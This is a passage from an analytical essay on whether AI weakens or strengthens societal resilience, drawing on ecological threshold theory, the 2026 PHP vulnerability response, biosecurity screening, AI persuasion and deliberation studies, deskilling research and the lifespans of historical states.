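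Jedlička's stronger argument against the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is that regimes differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party has tighter control over how firms deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues counter that countries compete. If some give up economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Differences between regimes are therefore a safeguard only if cautious countries can stay economically competitive. If they can, this also weakens the accumulative hypothesis, because a region that avoided collapse could help others recover.

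The last mechanism is psychological reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone feels is under threat. It could turn people against AI systems that watch or direct them, but only if they notice the threat, and gradual harms are hard to notice. People also grow attached to machines. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, which then gave them a sense of security while they were apart from their mothers. People who grow up with such bonds might defend AI against its critics.

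### Resistance can also be abrupt

Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself transform society, before the technology arrives or even if it never does, so he is not making a case for smooth change. He calls this transformation a social singularity, in contrast with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI development brings a sudden break with the past. If enough people believe that point is near, they may strike, revolt, ban AI or race to get there first. Their actions may change what developers build and could prevent the runaway AI that was forecast.

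Jedlička refers to threshold models of collective behaviour, which show why such a break might come without warning. A crowd of 100 might contain one person who will protest alone, another who will join once one person is protesting, another who will join once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only one person protests. A survey of opinions would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

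Jedlička says that the timing and outcome of a social singularity are hard to predict, and he does not claim to have a predictive model. Gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns that having escaped technological traps before does not guarantee that societies will do so again. His argument makes an unopposed decline less plausible, but it is compatible with the accumulative hypothesis, because a violent backlash could be the shock that causes a weakened society to collapse.

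### Whether ecology leaves out politics

Many social scientists have a more basic objection, that ideas from ecology fit societies poorly. In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) identify the concepts that cause the most friction, including thresholds, feedback, self-organisation, function and the boundary of a system. They would rather draw on several kinds of social theory than unify the disciplines under resilience. Function, for example, is hard to apply to a strike, which managers may see as a disturbance and workers as a repair.

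Other critics focus on power. They fear that resilience policies protect existing social relations and favour people who are already well off, as *What is equitable resilience?* (Matin, Forrester and Ensor, 2018) explains. One group's adaptation can also leave another more exposed. Folke, whose work helped establish the wider conception of resilience, conceded with his co-authors that researchers had often underestimated power relations. Matin and colleagues want to keep the concept but ask whose resilience a policy improves, and who has access to power, knowledge and resources.

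Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tested the criticism in *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?* (2017) by examining 183 papers on resilience. A third described adaptation as something people do intentionally, and 51% as something a system does by itself. *Who's got the power?* (2017), a summary of the study by Hahn's own institution, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, presents this as evidence that the field is not blind to power. But of 798 papers from 2001 to 2015, only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords. A word search is a crude test, since a paper can analyse conflict without using the word. Even so, the study shows only that resilience research can deal with politics and that much of it has not done so.

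Defenders of the ecological approach can also reply that political response is a kind of feedback, so a model can include it. The worked model from the first section shows what difference this makes. Add a response, r, that counteracts stress:

dx/dt = x − x³ − p + r

If people respond in proportion to how far functioning has dropped, their response is r = 1 − x. If their ability to respond also declines with functioning, it is r = x(1 − x), with no response once x falls below 0.

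| Response | Good state at p = 0.3 | Shock that reaches the edge at p = 0.3 | Stress at which the good state vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.385 |
| r = 1 − x | 0.89 | No edge | No threshold |
| r = x(1 − x) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The threshold disappears if society keeps its full ability to respond as it weakens. If that ability fades too, a stronger response moves the threshold further away but doesn't remove it. Before a shock, the two versions look almost the same at p = 0.3, with functioning at 0.89 and 0.88. The dispute between Jedlička and the writers he criticises therefore depends on whether people remain able to organise and correct their institutions despite the damage that AI does, which researchers could study.

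The reply shows that feedback models can include resistance, but it answers the objection about power less well. In the model, the response is automatic, whereas real people argue over what to do, and some benefit from the stress. The model also reduces society to a single number, x, and someone has to decide what that number measures. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear, a measure based on output, public order and recovery from shocks could be near its maximum while a measure of citizens' influence approached zero.

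## The case that AI makes society more resilient

In the model at the end of the previous section, a society that kept its full ability to respond to stress had no threshold. Optimists about AI expect it to strengthen that ability. AI can help people notice damage sooner, keep essential services running and repair what breaks, so on balance it may move society away from any threshold, even if it also does harm.

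AI could make society more resilient even while it increases harm. In the earlier example of harm and repair, damage levelled off at 40 units. Suppose AI raises the yearly damage from 10 units to 15 but lets people repair half of the outstanding total each year instead of a quarter. The damage then levels off at 30, because the rate of repair has grown proportionally more than the harm. A long list of useful AI tools is therefore not enough to show that resilience is growing, since harm may be growing faster than the rate of repair.

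### Three places to stop a harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the damage AI is likely to do without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They think society will need to adapt because AI gets harder to restrict as it gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology to keep it from helping terrorists would also keep medical students from using it to study the subject.

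In their account, developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before each of the last three steps. Suppose a criminal wants to use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret designs. The company can hide its staff's contact details, which makes the attempt harder (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that the attempt fails (defence). It can also plant false documents, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

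Avoidance and defence mostly reduce the number of shocks that reach society. Remedy has more effect on how large a shock society can withstand, so it is the most relevant of the three to the accumulative hypothesis. For a cyberattack on essential infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid, which are old precautions that don't require AI.

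Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results. This is close to adaptive resilience. They do not claim that the measures they give as examples work, and they worry that society may respond too slowly. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after it understood them, and some damage from AI might become permanent before society responds.

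One argument for defensive AI is that the best systems are ahead of the widely available ones, so defenders with early access could find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. This works only if people can make the repairs before similar systems become widely available.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, takes a similar approach. It divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting, and describes ways AI could help with each. But it calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most measures work against risks from AI. Its examples are of measures used against risks that did not involve AI. A large test came eight months after the report was published.

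### The PHP repairs

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with the help of an OpenAI model during an OpenAI-funded audit. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one, using OpenAI and Google models. Together, the two flaws let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server that used PHP.

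The response used both avoidance and defence. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several security companies prepared fixes in private for two months. They gave the fixes to the largest web hosts before telling the public, which protected many sites while keeping the details from attackers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked attempts to exploit the flaws.

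The secret leaked before the official patches came out on October 21. About 16 hours before the patches, decoy servers belonging to the security firm OffSeq received a request that looked like an attack, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. Governments and companies took hundreds of sites offline as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

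The feared mass break-ins did not happen. By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. Whittaker, who had expected mass hacks, credits both the coordination and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

This is the best case for the optimists. AI exposed a serious weakness in software that most of the internet shares, and people repaired much of it before a disaster. But AI had also helped make the weakness dangerous. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes researchers at Wiz, who say that exploiting the flaws took a chain of steps at the limit of what human experts could manage, and that AI greatly lowered this barrier. In the terms of the first section, AI narrowed the basin and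 then helped people widen it again. The net gain depends on whether attackers would have found the flaws anyway. The attempted attacks before October 21 suggest that some attackers had either found them or stolen the details.

Repair also lagged behind discovery. According to a security researcher interviewed for *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), about half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the project's patches. OffSeq lists fixes for some of these versions, but someone has to install them on servers that their owners may have forgotten. Whittaker notes that PHP's maintainers are receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. AI that finds faults faster than people can fix them adds to the list of known weaknesses without making anyone safer. This is why Gandhi and colleagues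 include the speed at which a country installs patches among their possible indicators of coping capacity.

A month later, researchers found a related flaw that reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). In December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The answer will stay uncertain because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had acted.

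### Outbreaks and storms

Bengio and colleagues expect AI to help detect outbreaks, develop treatments and forecast disasters. Evaluations of systems already in use show some of these benefits, but they measure how well a tool performs rather than how well a society copes with a shock.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran tens of thousands of the variants through four screening tools. Many got past because the software looks for resemblance to known threats. After updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

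The remaining 3% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of passing, someone who submitted 50 would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. But each rejected order might alert the company, so the screening still helps. As with PHP, AI revealed a gap that AI had made easier to exploit, and people closed most of it.

The gains look clearer in weather forecasting, which has no adversary. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted storm paths much better than the US weather service's main global model. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, the weather service model's five-day errors were about twice as large.

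A better forecast reduces damage only if people receive the warning and can act on it. Recovery can also stall because of problems that a better forecast can't fix. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after the storm, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

### AI in public argument

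To correct its mistakes, a society needs people who can agree on some facts and on what to do about them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could help people agree on facts. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the treatment group, and the effect had not faded two months later.

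Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 955 people and found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Their effect therefore seems to come mostly from the arguments rather than from any special trust in machines.

Language models can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A later conversation could reverse the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at misleading people. Whether persuasive AI helps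 public reasoning therefore depends heavily on who gives it instructions. The trials also recruited people to have these conversations, and someone committed to a conspiracy theory may never start one.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) addresses the second need, agreement about what to do. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

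The margin over the human mediators is modest, and it is much easier to agree on a paragraph than on a tax. Still, the study is direct evidence that AI can support coordination, one of the capacities that *Disempowerment spirals* says societies need to recover. The trial did not test whether the agreement would survive a campaign by people who stood to lose from it.

### Attackers have the same tools

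Each of these benefits has a hostile counterpart. The usual reply is that defenders can act first, as they mostly did with PHP, but attackers could have run the same search. Calif wrote, in a write-up Constantin cites, that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

Attackers can also use a patch to find out where to look, by comparing the old code with the new. Greig reports that with AI most attackers can turn such a comparison into a working exploit in under an hour. Defenders have to update every server, because an attacker needs only one that was missed.

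Defenders have a better option in the long run. The supply of old bugs is limited, and AI may help remove whole classes of them instead of finding them one at a time. Both PHP flaws involved mistakes in how a program handles memory, which some newer programming languages largely prevent. Bengio and colleagues say AI could convert old code into safer forms, and the US defence research agency DARPA is funding a project to do this. Success would reduce the slow driver itself, but the gain would shrink if people used AI to write large amounts of new code with new faults.

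Defenders also have an advantage in software that they lack in biology, because one fix can protect millions of machines within days, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. AI could therefore make society more resilient to attacks on websites but not to epidemics, and success in one area would not make up for a sufficiently bad failure in another.

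### A shared point of failure

If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same few AI systems, one fault could disable them all at once, along with the tools for repairing the damage. In the example at the start of this section, AI lets society repair half its damage each year, which keeps the total at 30. If the AI fails and people have lost their old skills, they might repair only a tenth of the damage each year. With harm continuing at 15 a year, the total would reach 42 after one year, above the level of 40 before AI, and would keep rising towards 150.

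Optimists can answer that this is a reason to keep spare capacity, not to avoid AI. Organisations can use several suppliers, maintain offline backups and practise working without AI.

Redundancy is hard to achieve, however, because two teams that use the same model may miss the same flaws. Calif and Wiz searched PHP independently, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz also used a Google model, which reduces the problem. Repairs can cause failures too. The US director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency to the patching of flaws that AI had found.

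Cost is another obstacle. Spare capacity looks like waste until something breaks, and it benefits many people who did not pay for it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect individual organisations to spend too little on resilience.

### Fading skills

The fallback also requires people who can still do the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after.

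If AI caused this drop, it reduced the doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study was observational, and the number of examinations at the centres also rose, from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, of which 734 used AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which could also help explain why the detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate in the earlier period.

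Some loss of skill would be acceptable if AI improved the overall result and was always available. People rarely regret forgetting how to do long division, for example. The loss matters for resilience when the AI fails or meets a case it cannot handle, and the harm then depends on how quickly people regain the skill. The Polish study did not follow the doctors through a period without AI, so it does not show whether they had lost a habit that a week of practice would restore or suffered the lasting loss in Battu's model. Regular unaided practice might prevent either kind of loss, but employers would have to pay for work that looks inefficient.

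### What each position predicts

Most of the evidence in favour of AI shows people finding faults sooner, predicting storms better and agreeing more often. These gains could raise engineering resilience while ecological resilience falls, as in the hospital network in the first section. The optimists' case would be much stronger if both small faults and large shocks became easier to survive, including shocks that disabled AI.

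The three positions make different predictions about a society that relies more and more on AI:

| Position | Recovery times | Size of shock that does lasting harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI erodes resilience until a shock brings collapse | Lengthen as harm builds up | Shrinks, until an ordinary shock is enough | Society stays collapsed even after the harms ease |
| Decline is smooth or meets resistance | Change little, or shorten once people organise | No threshold size, because harm grows in proportion to the pressure | Functioning returns as pressure eases, though lost influence may not |
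| AI makes society more resilient | Shorten, even when AI itself fails | Grows | People can repair most damage |

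## Whether ecosystems and societies really have thresholds

Unlike its rivals, the accumulative hypothesis depends on society having a threshold. There is good evidence of thresholds in some lakes and in small groups of people, but nobody has demonstrated one for a whole society. Even ecologists, who supplied the idea, disagree about how common thresholds are in nature.

### The dispute among ecologists

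The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his colleagues searched for thresholds in 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. Each result measured how much a pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing, changed an ecosystem process, such as plant growth. The team sorted the results into 36 datasets and looked for two signs of a threshold. If some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not, their responses should vary more widely as pressure rises. If every ecosystem is in one of two states, the responses should form two separate clumps.

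In 23 of the 36 datasets, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and only three of those fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbes. In none of the 36 did the responses cluster into two groups. Many of the experiments applied more pressure than ecosystems now face, so it is hard to argue that thresholds exist but only at pressures not yet reached.

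This is not reassuring, because some ecosystems changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. Harm can accumulate without a threshold, as it does in the first section's smooth model.

Other ecologists still consider thresholds common. Gough, Buma and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists*, describe ecosystems that absorb heavy damage with little loss of function and then change abruptly when the disturbance gets worse. Their account of how slow and sudden pressures combine closely resembles the accumulative hypothesis. A long drought uses up an ecosystem's reserves, and then extreme weather or an insect outbreak pushes it into a different state.

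Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, including Hillebrand, think the camps have not settled their dispute partly because they study different ecosystems, at different scales, with different kinds of evidence (*Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, 2022). Researchers who study a lake because it changed dramatically will find more thresholds than researchers who average the results of thousands of experiments that were not designed to find them.

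### How pooled data can hide a threshold

Suppose ten lakes each turn from clear to cloudy in a single step, but at different levels of pollution. As pollution rises, the lakes turn one by one, so their average clarity falls steadily even though no lake declines gradually.

With perfect measurements, two separate clumps of lakes, one clear and one cloudy, would still reveal the thresholds, but natural variation can fill the gap between them. Two equal bell-shaped clumps merge into one hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. For example, if turning cloudy lowers a lake's clarity by 10 units, the clumps merge when lakes in the same state vary with a standard deviation of more than 5. When Hillebrand's team simulated data with known thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide the clumps.

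Shocks also make thresholds harder to identify, because a lake hit by a violent storm will tip at a lower level of pollution than one that isn't.

Hillebrand's team accept that their analysis cannot rule out tipping points, but they argue that a threshold nobody can detect is a poor basis for policy. Critics answer that knowing a threshold exists helps even if its position is uncertain, because people who share a resource may then limit their use of it. For the accumulative hypothesis, the dispute means that thresholds are possible but should not be assumed.

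Some shifts may also be too slow for experiments, which rarely follow organisms for more than a few tens of generations. Seddon (2021), in *Special feature*, introduces nine studies that used remains in sediments to track ecosystems over centuries or millennia. In southern Congo, closed forest took at least 500 years to become open savanna, although ecologists usually regard the two as alternative states and expect an abrupt shift between them. Hillebrand's team object that no evidence could count against thresholds if critics can always say the record was too short to show one.

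The sediments also show that whether an ecosystem appears to have a threshold can depend on what researchers measure. In some peatlands, the mix of moss species changed suddenly when the water table crossed a certain depth, but the range of functional traits among the mosses stayed the same. A society could likewise change its institutions quickly and still perform the same functions.

### A group convention can tip

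The clearest evidence of tipping among people comes from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten online groups of 20 people who earned money for agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers introduced confederates who pushed for an alternative. The researchers varied the share of confederates and let every member of a group interact with every other.

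*The 25 percent tipping point for social change* reports that minorities of about a quarter of a group consistently overturned an established convention. Standard economic theory had suggested that 51% would have to start the change.

A simple model, which is not the researchers' own, shows how a minority can change the name a whole group uses. Suppose a committed minority of a large group always uses the new name, while everyone else uses whichever name they heard more often in their last three encounters. If the minority is 15%, about 6% of the others will by chance hear the new name at least twice in three encounters. They switch, so everyone hears the new name more often and more people switch, until the whole group uses it. If the minority is 10%, the process stalls with about 17% of the group using the new name.

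The tipping point in this model is 11%. It rises to about 17% if people remember five encounters and 26% if they remember thirteen, because longer memories make people less sensitive to chance. A quarter is therefore not a universal threshold, and Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting. In *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) report tipping points of 25–40% in a few laboratory experiments and note that even fewer trials have tested the idea in real life.

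The participants in these groups gained by agreeing and had no stake in which name won, whereas people in a state can lose money, rights or their lives when its rules change. The confederates also faced no organised opposition, but politics often has committed people on both sides. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* models that situation mathematically. If one side's committed share is above a critical value in the model, extra supporters on the other side bring only gradual gains, with no tipping point.

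People also do not simply copy the majority. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports an experiment in which 148 people in 20 small groups chose repeatedly between two options. It argues from the results that models need to include inertia, the tendency to stick with an earlier choice, and trend-seeking, the tendency to follow an option that is gaining ground. Inertia would delay a group's change, and trend-seeking would speed it up once it began.

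The biggest difference is that the group loses nothing by swapping one name for another. The experiment shows that reinforcing feedback between people can push a group past a threshold, but not that a society can lose its ability to feed or govern itself this way.

### The lifespans of premodern states

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures, to estimate how historical states' risk of ending changed with age. If states did not age, one that had lasted 200 years would be no more likely to end in the next year than one that had lasted 20. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that their risk of ending did not rise with age.

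Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern appeared among 324 states in one database and 291 polities in another. It also held when they left out dynasties, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an essay by their co-author Luke Kemp. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

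The researchers interpret the rise as a loss of resilience. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another co-author, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Possible causes of this loss include inequality, environmental damage and growing complexity, but the study did not establish which, if any, was responsible.

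A rising risk of collapse fits the accumulative hypothesis, but it would also appear without a threshold. Suppose a shock arrives once a decade on average, and the chance that it is larger than a margin m is e^(−m/0.2), so large shocks are rarer than small ones. In the first section's model with two stable states, the yearly risk of collapse rises from 0.07% with no stress to about 1.1% at p = 0.3. In the smooth model, society recovers from any shock, but suppose a neighbour conquers it whenever its functioning falls below 0.25. The yearly risk of conquest then rises from 0.24% to about 1.1% over the same range of stress. The historical record would look similar in both cases, although only the first society has a tipping point.

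States can also end by conquest. In the simulations of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30% of states fall to internal crises and growing neighbours annex the rest. The database of 324 states also counts several kinds of ending. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that an end may be the collapse of political, economic and social institutions, a change of political form, as when Rome went from republic to empire, or just a new ruling elite. Many of these endings would not count as collapse under the adaptive conception of resilience.

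The levelling off is ambiguous too. If half of all states faced a constant risk of 2% a year and the other half 0.5%, the average risk would fall from 1.25% to about 0.8% over a century without any state becoming safer, because most of the fragile states would have gone. This loss of fragile states could also make the risk among old states look flat while each survivor continued to weaken.

Sorting of this kind lowers the average risk with age, so it cannot explain the rise in the first two centuries, but missing records might. To count as a state in Kemp's database, a polity needed institutions that could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died may therefore be absent, which would make young states look safer than they were. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that many countries had a U-shaped risk, high at first,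 then steady, then rising again. Ageing is a reasonable interpretation of the premodern data, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the number of states suggests. Slower recovery before a collapse would be more direct evidence of thresholds, and researchers have looked for it in the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest.

### Societies have no single slow driver

A lake's threshold may depend mainly on one thing, such as its nutrient load. Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, argue that social change rarely has such a single driver. They suggest that the convention experiment may be an exception, because the size of the committed minority could explain the result. Complex civilisations usually collapsed from several interacting causes, and scholars still dispute how much each contributed.

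Adding one more term to the worked model shows why this makes a critical point hard to find:

dx/dt = ax − x³ − p

Here a is the strength of the reinforcing feedback, which was 1 in the original version. The good state disappears at p = 2(a/3)^1.5. This threshold is 0.385 when a is 1, about 0.28 when a is 0.8 and 0.14 when a is 0.5. If a is 0 or less, there is only one stable state, and functioning declines without a tipping point. Researchers who measured only stress would see one society collapse at 0.2 and another survive 0.3, and might wrongly conclude that there was no threshold. Stress is also a sum of many things, so a society might reach the same total through unemployment, distrust or war.

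Models of collective action can behave in the same way. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* models crowds like the protesters described earlier, but places them on a social network and includes some people who will act whatever others do. If fewer than about half the population is open to acting, participation grows smoothly with the number of these committed people. If more are open to it, participation can jump when the committed share passes a point between roughly 15% and 22%, and if that share later shrinks, participation does not fall back at the same point. A society could therefore have a threshold in some decades and not in others, depending on how many people are open to acting.

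Political actors can also create new feedbacks that slow or redirect a change even after a tipping point, as Winkelmann and colleagues point out. Social thresholds may still exist, but this counts against treating them as fixed values that a regulator could look up, such as a safe amount of automation.

### How to tell a threshold from a fast change

The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether a system has crossed a threshold. In autumn 2018, about 5% of Germans named the environment as an important problem. A year later, after mass protests by the youth climate movement Fridays for Future, 40–60% did, according to polls that Winkelmann and colleagues cite. Even a rise this steep may not be tipping. If concern faded as soon as the protests or the news coverage stopped, opinion would only have been following its causes. By contrast, the forest in Congo moved between what may be two stable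 states far too slowly for anyone living there to notice.

Better evidence would be two different states that persist under the same conditions. Centola's groups provide it, because the same people with the same incentives could settle on either convention. Forest and savanna may be another case, since they can meet at a sharp border. Whole societies are much harder to compare. A stable country and a collapsed one almost always differ in wealth, neighbours and history, and any of these could explain the different outcomes even if there is no second stable state.

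Hysteresis is easier to look for in a single society, because researchers can follow that society as the pressure eases. But they could easily misjudge the result, as attempts to clean up lakes show. Managers removed fish that eat the animals that graze on plankton, so that these grazers would multiply and clear the water of algae. Norberg and colleagues report that the water often cleared for a while but that long-term results were less good, partly because sediments released nutrients back into the water. A system pushed into a good state stays there only if that state is stable under present conditions. A brief recovery therefore does not prove that the old state has returned, and a relapse may mean that the pressure never really went away.

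A convincing case also needs a feedback that researchers can name and measure. Seddon describes two lakes in China's Yangtze basin whose algae changed abruptly, one in the 1950s and the other in the 1970s. A change in the surrounding basin caused the shift in one lake. In the other, nutrients built up and altered processes inside the lake until it moved to an alternative state. Researchers could not have distinguished the two explanations using the algae records alone.

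Some historical models include mechanisms for collapse. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state in which factions choose between accepting the existing order and a costly rebellion. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is harmless until political inequality has built up, after which it can cause sudden collapse. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. This closely resembles the accumulative hypothesis, but Lawson and Oak lacked precise data and could check only how much the result depended on their assumptions. Identifying a reinforcing feedback is also not enough to show that a threshold exists, because balancing feedback may outweigh it. Eker and colleagues found that research on social tipping concentrates on reinforcing feedback and often presents its evidence as narrative.

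The word "threshold" can mislead because it can also mean a cutoff that researchers choose. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, reviewed 17 cases of collapse, identified 14 mechanisms and called for numerical thresholds to define collapse. For example, counting a society as collapsed when it loses half its population would make cases easier to compare. But a society can cross that kind of threshold during a smooth decline and later recover.

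In the models of knowledge and adaptive capacity described earlier, AI could create two stable states through feedbacks. To show that this happens, researchers would have to find that communities with the same use of AI can stay at different levels of knowledge, or that knowledge fails to return when communities give AI up. Battu's proposed experiment would test for the first effect on a small scale.

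## Whether lost resilience can be detected before a collapse

A lasting failure to recover is the clearest evidence of a threshold, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. In the first section's model, stress lowers both the recovery rate and the margin for shocks, so small disturbances take longer to fade as the threshold approaches, even while the society still works. This is called critical slowing down. Looking for it doesn't require a large shock, because strikes, bad harvests and price rises disturb societies all the time, and slower recovery changes the pattern these disturbances leave in the records.

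### How slow recovery appears in data

Near a stable state, a small displacement shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. If the recovery rate is k, the fraction left after a time t is e^(−kt). Each measurement therefore still contains part of the disturbance present at the previous one. The correlation between successive measurements, or autocorrelation, is:

autocorrelation = e^(−k × interval)

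Slow recovery also makes a system fluctuate more widely. Random disturbances keep adding to the variance, the average squared distance from the stable state, while recovery removes it at 2k times its current size. The two balance when:

variance = noise variance / (2k)

Here the noise variance is the amount that new disturbances add per unit of time. Both formulas follow from the standard equations in Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*. With one measurement per unit of time, the worked model gives these values:

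| Stress (p) | Recovery rate (k) | Autocorrelation | Variance relative to p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

At p = 0.3, functioning has dropped by only about a fifth, but the variance has more than doubled and the autocorrelation has tripled. The values in the last row are approximate because the formulas assume that disturbances are small compared with the distance to the basin's edge.

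Researchers look for increases in both variance and autocorrelation because either can rise without a loss of resilience. Variance rises when disturbances get larger. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on their size, but it rises if they last longer, as when long droughts replace single dry years.

The data must also be frequent and cover a long period. With only one measurement of the model society every five units of time, the autocorrelation would be almost zero at p = 0 and 0.01 at p = 0.3, then jump to 0.39 at p = 0.38, when collapse was very close. With only ten measurements, the standard error of an autocorrelation is about 0.3, about the same as the whole rise from 0.14 to 0.42.

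### Eight centuries of Pueblo building

Few records of past societies are that detailed, but one comes from Pueblo settlements in the American Southwest. Archaeologists have spent a century collecting timber there, and the tree rings show the year each tree was felled. The rings also record the climate. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses them to get yearly figures for both building activity and the share of land fit for growing maize, from about AD 500 to 1300.

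Building boomed and slumped several times over those centuries. Most of the slumps matched breaks that archaeologists had already identified from changes in pottery, architecture and settlement. The researchers chose the start of each slump by eye and left the slump out of the analysis. They removed the long-term trend because a trend can create autocorrelation by itself. They then calculated autocorrelation and variability in a moving window, usually 60 years long.

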